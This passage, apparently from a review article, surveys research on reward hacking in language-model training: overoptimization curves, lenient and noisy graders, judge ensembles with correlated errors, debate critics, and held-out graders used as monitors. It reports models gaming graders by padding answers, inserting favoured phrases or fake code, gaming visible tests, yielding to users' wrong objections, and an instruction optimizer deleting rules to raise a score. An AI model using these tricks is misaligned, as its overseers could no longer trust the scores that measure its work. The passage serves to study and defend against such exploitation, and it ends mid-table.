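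Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ with height $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with height $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1, one standard deviation above the starting policy, at a distance of 2 (a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 attempts). At a distance of 3, or about 22,000 attempts, it has dropped to 0.75. At a distance of 4 the whole gain is gone, but getting there would take about 24 million attempts. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because it doesn't depend on the original policy to produce a rare output. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold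 score peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.72 and is back to zero at 7.39.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying alternatives against the data, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the quality of the answers.

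Gao and colleagues inferred that something besides noise was widening the gap, since noise alone would have let quality keep rising with the score. They mainly suspect that the policy starts producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length and continues to do so even when answers have become far too long.

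Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves bent down less sharply. More training data also helped. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance and acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

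The gold model makes these curves smooth and easy to measure, but it is also a learned reward model with the same GPT-3 architecture as the graders it checks. If it shares some of their errors, the experiment understates the true gap. The experiment also can't detect any decline that comes from a difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings are better evidence that the decline is real, though Gao's data show its shape more clearly.

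### A generous grader under exact supervision

Researchers have since deliberately damaged exact graders to find out which errors do the most harm. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a single explanation of why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and only 124,416 combinations were possible. A program could therefore work out exactly which features had determined each decision, and this program, rather than people, judged quality.

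The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of necessary features that the explanation cited). If three features determined the decision and the explanation cites eight, including those three, precision is 0.375, recall is 1, and the reward is 0.55. The researchers also built a generous grader that only checked whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. It gives the same explanation full marks because it does not penalize irrelevant features.

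After 150 training steps against the generous grader, the model scored 0.940 with that grader on 96 held-out cases, but the exact reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the exact reward fell to 0.639, and the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 during training. Two runs trained on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 and 0.905, so the model could improve at the task when the grader rewarded the right thing.

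A grader that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision failed differently, because it gave nearly every attempt full marks. The scores within a group were therefore identical, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The exact reward ended at 0.714.

The evidence that generous grading does harm is stronger than the evidence for how much harm it does. The researchers repeated the main comparison in ten runs with different software, and several runs also used a different model or training set-up. The generous grader did worse than the exact reward in all ten, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the shortfalls ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why they were smaller.

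### Why random errors do less harm

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems, again in single answers, and measured the results with an exact answer checker.

| Training reward | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.3% |
| Exact verdicts | 44.4% |
| Exact verdicts, 10% flipped at random | 42.1% and 45.9% (two runs) |
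| Correct format only | 26.0% and 22.5% (two runs) |

Flipping 10% of verdicts barely reduced accuracy. Rewarding format alone eliminated most of the gain, although accuracy still ended above its starting level. By then, 97% of answers had the required format, so the reward was near its maximum and provided little further training signal.

Random flips in the grader's verdicts do little harm because they don't favour any particular behaviour. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a right answer gets an average reward of $1 - \varepsilon$ and a wrong one gets $\varepsilon$. In a large group where half the attempts are right, exact verdicts give right answers an advantage of +1 and wrong answers −1. With 10% flips, these become +0.8 and −0.8 on average. The training signal is weaker but has the same direction, and Hou points out that the usual training software rescales its updates, which largely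 restores the strength. The flips also average out over many groups and steps.

Selection lacks this protection. When Hou used the same flipped verdicts to pick one of 32 answers, selection lost 43% of its possible gain, because a wrong answer flipped to a pass could be picked as easily as a right one.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote short programs. Its average score was within 1 percentage point of the score from training without noise at the tested noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the uncertainty allows for larger losses. They caution that the overall error rate doesn't fully describe the signal a policy learns from.

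A policy can learn a grader's systematic errors and adapt its answers to them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic and added different faults to an exact grader. When the grader rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models improved more slowly at first. They then learned to give correct answers in other formats and reached about the same level as with an exact grader.

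False acceptances had worse effects. In one experiment, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", right or wrong. The models began their answers with the word and kept most of their correct reasoning, but their accuracy levelled off lower. In another, the grader accepted any answer containing "python". The models started writing imitation code and invented output in place of the arithmetic, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

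A generous grader harms training only if it favors some outputs over others. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a grader which adds the same amount to every score still ranks all outputs correctly. The usual training rule subtracts the group's average score, which removes the extra amount. A grader that is generous only towards padded explanations changes the ranking and rewards the policy for padding.

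Heavy random noise can still do serious damage. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested graders that sometimes misread whether an explanation had cited each feature. With a 5% chance of misreading each feature, the exact reward ended at 0.821. With a 15% chance it ended at 0.678 and 0.648, and with 30% at 0.641. These last three scores are below the starting level and about as bad as with the generous grader. This is much more noise than in Hou's experiment, because with ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one affects about 80% of attempts.

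For a fairer comparison, the researchers measured how often each grader scored the worse of two explanations higher. Relative to this rate, and after allowing for steps in which the model learned nothing, graders that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underestimated it. The second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The noisy graders' scores also gave some warning, ending about 0.15 below the exact reward at a 15% misreading rate, whereas the generous grader's scores were near perfect.

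### Improvement without training

A system can exploit a grader even when the model's weights don't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that review contracts and other documents for a business. A second language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps versions that score well. In one compliance task, a judge checked whether the agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched those of human contract reviewers. The optimizer added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favored. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

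This field report used single runs and test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so its percentages are rough. It still shows that the wording of the explanations could raise the score substantially without improving the work.

Optimization also made the same system's work worse in one case. A data-processing fault had relabelled some contract violations as acceptable clauses, so when the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge marked those reports as false alarms. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the score improved because the agent had stopped finding real problems.

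Wahi's comparison of optimization methods treats changing weights, selecting among answers and changing instructions as three ways to exploit the same grader. Developers can read instructions, so a fixed passage of words the grader favours is easier to spot there than in a model's weights. It can still be hard to predict how a small edit to the instructions will change the agent's behaviour.

### Why checking the grader beforehand is not enough

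Developers usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with trusted ones on a sample of existing outputs. Training then changes the outputs. Suppose a grader passes anything containing a certain phrase, 1% of outputs contain it, and 60% of those are wrong. The phrase causes false passes in only 0.6% of outputs, and a validation sample of 100 will probably contain none. Training makes the phrase more common because outputs containing it always pass. If every output eventually contains it and the work is no better, the same grader wrongly passes 60% of outputs.

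Egashira and colleagues observed this process. In one experiment, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after which almost every attempt got the same reward and learning stalled. Accuracy could also collapse when this share started very low. A grader with a higher initial error rate sometimes did less damage than one with a lower rate, so the initial rate did not reliably predict the outcome.

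A grader can lose accuracy even if the policy never trains against it. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Its rankings matched human labellers' choices in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

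Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found the same problem in judges trained to choose the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. The study trained the judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Unfamiliarity with the newer answers was probably part of the cause, because training judges on them raised accuracy in every combination, by up to 7.6 points. Stronger models' answers may also be harder to judge. The study did not train any policy against the judges, and doing so might have made the drop larger.

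Updating the grader during training should therefore help. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit of dividing a run into $k$ equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh labels before each stage. If the coefficients stay the same and the stages' distances add up to $d$, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, a fixed grader leaves no gain at a distance of 7.39, whereas two stages would leave a gain of 2.56. This is a projection from the fitted curve, and the researchers expect it to fail if the stages become too short.

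Developers can also test a grader on bad outputs that the current policy rarely produces. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote sets of explanations that were faithful, incomplete, padded or wrong, and checked how each grader ranked them. The generous grader ranked the worse explanation higher in about 21% of pairs, mainly because it could not detect padding. The grader that checked only the decision was no better than chance. The test exposed the generous grader's weakness before any policy had exploited it, but only because the researchers thought to include padded explanations.

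## Does rewarding agents with several graders prevent the problem?

Arunkumar and colleagues' generous grader did not check for irrelevant features. A second grader that did would have lowered the combined score of an explanation padded with them. How much an ensemble reduces the reward for exploiting such a weakness depends on how it combines the scores and how often its graders make the same mistake.

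### Five ways to combine three scores

Suppose three graders score two versions of the supplier memo. One version is padded with the stock sentences about delivery delays, which two graders accept and the third checks against the suppliers' records. The other has no padding and is fairly good.

| Rule (invented figures) | Padded memo (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | Plain memo (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.67 |
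| Median | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Unanimity (every grader must give at least 0.5) | Fail | Pass |

The penalty in the fourth row is the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses:

$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

For the padded memo, the mean is 0.70 and the squared distances from it are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. They average 0.08, so with $\lambda = 1$ the reward is 0.62.

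The mean and the median both prefer the padded memo. The median ignores the one grader that detected the problem, and the mean only dilutes the extra credit from the other two. A policy can therefore gain reward by fooling some of the graders even if it does worse with the rest. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the sum of a judge's ordinary score and a bonus of 0.5, given whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise in the answer. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. The experiment was designed to reproduce reward hacking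 rather than to test ensembles, but it shows that including one sound judge in a sum is not enough protection.

Taking the minimum or median score also requires graders that use the same scale. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learns only which answer is better, so adding 5 to all its scores for a question would not affect its training. If one model happens to score every answer lower than the others do, the minimum will always be its score, and the others will have no influence. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

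### What the strict rules reject

The dissenting grader may be wrong. Suppose a memo is excellent, and the third grader gives it 0.3 only because it never received the charts. The scores are again 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish this memo from the padded one. Compared with three scores of 0.9, the third grader's mistake lowers the memo's score by 0.20 under the mean, 0.28 with the penalty and 0.60 under the minimum. It leaves the median unchanged, but turns a pass into a rejection under unanimity.

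These losses grow with the number of graders. If each of three graders independently fails 10% of good work, requiring a unanimous pass rejects 27.1% of that work, while a majority vote rejects 2.8%.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured this trade-off with three small judges from different developers. The judges decided whether short factual claims were true without looking anything up. Zhou and Lin had made half of the claims false by changing a number or a name. They did not train a policy.

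| Altered detail | Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Majority | 58.1% | 42.7% |
| Number | Unanimity | 27.3% | 20.1% |
| Name | Majority | 63.9% | 11.9% |
| Name | Unanimity | 39.4% | 3.5% |

For altered numbers, requiring unanimity roughly halved the number of both true and false claims accepted. About 58% of accepted claims were true under either rule, so the stricter rule did not make accepted claims more reliable. For altered names, unanimity raised the true share of accepted claims from 84% to 92%.

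A model in training can sometimes avoid wrong rejections, as Egashira and colleagues' models did by switching formats. But it learns nothing from a task if a strict rule rejects every attempt.

### Why extra graders stop helping

Suppose every grader's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two graders have correlation $r$. The average of $k$ graders then has an error variance of

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

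The first term in the square brackets adds up the graders' own variances, and the second adds up the covariances between pairs. With three graders and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.73, times a single grader's. Adding graders shrinks only the second part of the final expression, so at this correlation the variance never falls below 0.6 times a single grader's.

| Number of graders | Error variance, $r = 0$ | Error variance, $r = 0.6$ |
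|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.60 |

Averaging graders whose errors are correlated improves quality only slightly. In the earlier best-of-100 example, averaging three graders with an error correlation of 0.6 raises the average quality of the chosen attempt from 1.77 to 1.90, and adding more such graders could raise it to at most 1.98. Three graders with independent errors would raise it to 2.17, and a perfect grader would raise it to 2.51.

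*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that the true reward would produce. It also proves that if the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one that is optimal for their biased average reward.

Requiring every grader to approve an output also can't reduce the error rate below the share of bad outputs that all the graders wrongly pass. Suppose each of three graders wrongly passes 10% of bad outputs. If their errors were independent, all three would pass only 0.1%. But suppose 4% of bad outputs contain a trick that gets past every grader, and each grader independently passes 6.25% of the rest. Each grader still passes 10% overall, but all three pass 4.02%, about 40 times as many as with independent errors. Ten graders would still pass 4%. The correlation between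 any two graders' errors in this example is only 0.375.

Nearly all the bad outputs that pass every grader contain the trick that fools them all. Requiring unanimous approval therefore rewards the policy for that trick and almost never for any other, so the 4% can grow during training.

Zhou and Lin's judges tended to make the same mistakes. Among false claims that a stronger model could identify, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with altered numbers and 3.1% of those with altered names. These rates are 3.1 and 18 times what independent errors would produce. A panel of larger judges did no better on scientific claims. All three accepted 21 of 190 false ones, compared with 10 for the small judges. Giving the small judges a trusted text to check against reduced unanimous false passes to zero for altered numbers, altered names and scientific claims.

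### The first experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. It adapted the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy that wrote single answers. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on the same data, labelled by the gold model, but with different random seeds. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human annotators disagree.

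The first experiment used the ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with an average single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when labels were flipped. With the minimum or the penalised mean, the gold score didn't decline under either label condition, but the plain mean overoptimized when labels were flipped.

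The ensemble was less effective under reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum or the penalised mean of its scores reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model eliminated the decline, with no notable loss in the gold score. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, which considerably limited how much the policy improved.

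Disagreement among the five reward models helps explain why the rules performed differently. With flipped labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when disagreement reduced the reward. Training on the mean had let the policy move towards answers that some of the models overrated. Adding a fourth model brought a noticeable gain and adding a fifth brought little, as the variance formula would suggest.

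Ensembles take a lot of compute because every member has to score every response. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) obtained similar gold scores with three separate reward models and with one network that has three outputs, and the single network takes less compute to train.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from people. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model trained further on preferences, so reward models built on the same pretrained model may make the same errors. To test this, they pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the later training. The policies wrote single summaries or replies.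 PaLM 2 and a larger reward model trained on the same preference data evaluated the trained policies. No people rated them.

Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When such an ensemble was used to pick the best of several Reddit summaries, the larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores fell most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles. PaLM 2's ratings showed more declines than the larger reward model's scores did, probably because PaLM 2 had not been trained on the same preferences. The rule for combining scores made little difference here. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum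 was generally worse than the alternatives, contrary to what Coste and colleagues found with flipped labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found tricks that every ensemble member rewarded. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human preference data, but about half of the policy's replies after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. The researchers' explanation is that ensemble members disagree usefully about outputs similar to their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when the policy's outputs move far from that data.

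### How often models make the same mistakes

Using graders from different developers, instead of copies trained with different seeds, may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no connection between them is publicly known.

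Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. They measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

For example, two graders that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. They found that it was higher for more capable models, even between models from different developers. They also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after accounting for those models' accuracy. A policy that resembles its judges may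 therefore start training with the errors they are least likely to detect.

The most direct measurement for panels comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Turning the variance formula upside down gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

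$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

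The nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, so ambiguous items can't explain all of the overlap. Choosing the best judge from each developer didn't help, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. Kohli cautions that correlations may differ for open-ended work. All these studies measured errors on fixed questions, so they can't show how many errors the judges would share on outputs from a policy trained to maximize their scores.

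### Better verdicts and sturdier rewards

An ensemble can judge fixed outputs more accurately without being harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues divide a judge's error into a bias that depends on the output, $B$, and random noise, $\varepsilon$:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Asking the same judge several times and averaging its scores reduces the noise $\varepsilon$ but does not change $B$. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests this method on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a judge has to score one correct answer above three others. Reducing noise can improve accuracy on these fixed answers, but a policy in training can still learn to produce whatever increases $B$.

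The same caution applies to learned combinations of judges. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to combine ten judges, each with its own criterion, such as truthfulness or clarity. The network explained 58% of the variation in preferences, compared with 50% for the judges' mean and 35% for the best single judge. But the preferences came from a language model playing various personas, and the researchers did not train a policy against the network.

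Two studies from 2026 did train policies on combined scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, with judges scoring the answers against rubrics. The trained model's results depended substantially on which judge was used. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge, although a developer may not know in advance which judge that is. A method that gave more weight to confident judges and excluded an answer from the training update when the judges strongly disagreed did better than any judge used alone on both HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond. Unlike a penalty, exclusion doesn't discourage the model from giving a good answer that one judge misreads, though it doesn't reward the answer either. Exclusion doesn't help when all the judges overrate an answer.

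Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, used an averaged ensemble of reward models as a comparison for their own method. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Averaged ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that game the visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% |
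| Rate of giving in to a user's wrong objection | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 |

The ensemble undid 31% of the increase in gaming, 53% of the increase in giving in to users, and 61% of the increase in length. However, in the experiment on giving in to users, the helpfulness score was lower with the ensemble (66.9) than with one reward model (79.2). GPT-4 classified which programs had gamed the tests. The researchers' own method, which trains a detector on the reward model's internal activity, reduced gaming to 18.4%. They had less reason to tune the ensemble than their own method, so a carefully tuned ensemble might do better than these figures.

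### A critic in place of more judges

In debate training, the judge sees an argument against the output before deciding. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. An answer checker measured true accuracy but supplied no reward in the debate runs.

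The policy first writes a solution as the solver, then reads that solution as the critic and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25, so each role gains what the other loses. After training, only the solver's first answer matters, and the developer can discard the critic.

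The comparison run also averaged eight votes from the same judge, but it had no critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, so averaging one judge's votes did not prevent reward hacking. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
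| Judge after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The researchers consider debate's stability more important than the extra two points, since a developer without an answer checker wouldn't know when to stop training. But part of that stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower training would delay a decline, but it does not readily explain the higher peak.

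The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in such runs, in a companion post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Even in successful runs, the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that solutions contained a catastrophic flaw. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but could also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues add that in a similar experiment by another team, on easier problems, accuracy rose while the critic's exploitation of the judge worsened.

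The extra judges in an ensemble give verdicts whose errors may overlap, and the judges stay the same while the policy changes. A critic argues about the particular output and trains alongside the solver, so it can learn to point out new tricks as they appear. Zhou and Lin's result with trusted texts also suggests that giving the same judges better information can remove errors that a larger panel would share. But Kenton and colleagues compared debate with repeated votes from one judge, so their experiment can't show whether debate beats a panel of different models.

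### From single answers to agents

None of these training experiments used agents, so applying their results to agents is an inference. One reason for optimism is that developers can grade an agent's work using very different kinds of evidence. In Im's customer-service study, the judge approved nearly all of the eleven episodes with forbidden changes, but a reward that required both the judge and the database check to pass would have given all eleven nothing. By the variance formula, averaging two equally accurate graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 leaves 55% of a single grader's error variance. With a correlation of 0.6, no number of graders can bring it below 60%, so a developer may gain more from adding one different kind of check than from adding several more judges.

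However, agents produce much of the evidence that graders read. If an agent's final report describes tests it never ran, every judge that sees only the report gets the same false information, even if the judges come from different developers. A critic could expose the missing tests only by inspecting the agent's files and the record of its actions, and it would then have to convince the judge within its own word limit.

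## How do held-out graders reveal that training has gone wrong?

A held-out grader supplies no reward, so training never directly pushes the policy towards outputs that this grader overrates. If the training grader's score keeps rising after the held-out grader's score has stopped, the extra points probably come from mistakes that only the training grader makes.

### The procedure

1. Before training, the developer chooses one or more held-out graders and a fixed set of tasks outside the training set, and changes neither during the run.
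2. At regular intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint and has it attempt those tasks.
3. The training grader and the held-out graders score the same outputs, with the same rubric if there is one. Any difference between the scores then comes from the graders and not from the tasks.
4. The developer plots both average scores against training steps, and stops the run or inspects the outputs when the proxy score rises and the held-out score does not.

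Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, did this every 20 steps while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write single answers. The training grader was gpt-4o-mini, and the held-out grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much. On hard medical questions from HealthBench, both scores rose at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the held-out score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then every answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

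The reason to stop training is that the held-out score has levelled off or fallen. The size of its gap from the training score matters less. A held-out judge that is always 20 points stricter than the training grader produces a large gap from the start, but Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The gap can also widen while quality keeps improving, as it did in the earlier best-of-n example with normally distributed errors.

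Yang and colleagues concede that the held-out judge's scores could fall even if the answers got no worse, because the judge's own errors may change as the policy changes. They therefore looked at individual criteria. The training grader passed many that the held-out judge failed, and these made up almost all of the disagreements. The reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria.

In the science run, stopping undefended training at its peak held-out score would have worked better than continuing to train with the study's main defence, which leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. With about half the criteria left out, the held-out score averaged 57.4% over steps 400 to 600, compared with 50.4% without the defence. The undefended run had earlier peaked at 67.5%. That peak is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, and there was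 only one run per condition.

### What else can flatten the curve

A held-out score can also stay flat because the policy can't learn the task from the training it gets, whatever the grader. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used exact answers as the held-out check, which removes doubts about the held-out grader itself. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. Eight different judges, in 12 pairings with the policies, supplied the reward without seeing the correct answer. These are three of the results for the smaller policy after 150 steps:

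| Judge that supplied the reward | Held-out answers the judge accepts | Held-out answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A perfect grader would have produced much the same flat curve as the one in the last row, which looks like mild reward hacking. When Wang trained the same policy on the true answers, its accuracy rose by only 2.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. The larger policy gained 5.4 points from the true answers but no detectable amount from the judges, so its lack of improvement was due to the judges. Few developers can run this comparison, since they use a judge because they have no answer key.

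The way the developer samples outputs can also hide a problem. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the two policies' accuracy had risen by 13 and 23 points when they sampled each word at random in proportion to its probability, but by only 0.4 and 3.5 points when they always took the most likely next word. Training had mostly made the policies more consistent. A held-out curve based on random samples would have shown a substantial improvement, little of which would have reached users whose answers were generated by always taking the most likely word.

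In Wang's runs, hacking also usually began before training stopped helping. In 33 of 42 runs, the judge was accepting many more wrong answers before accuracy on the training problems peaked. A developer who stopped at the first sign of exploitation might therefore have missed some real improvement, although much of that later rise in accuracy was also a gain in consistency.

### Scale AI's rubric study

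Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI gave the fullest account of the procedure in a study published in May 2026. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained to write single answers to either medical or scientific questions. They used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science training prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained the policy once against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other training settings the same. They also trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only on the medical prompts with the weak grader.

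Before training, the researchers compared each candidate grader's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the majority verdict of their reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and it was usually too lenient when it disagreed. On 19.8% of all science criteria, it gave a pass where the panel gave a fail. The reverse happened on only 4.4%.

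Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the panel was a suitable reference by comparing it with medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts in each field. They calculated F1 separately for passes and failures and averaged the two.

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
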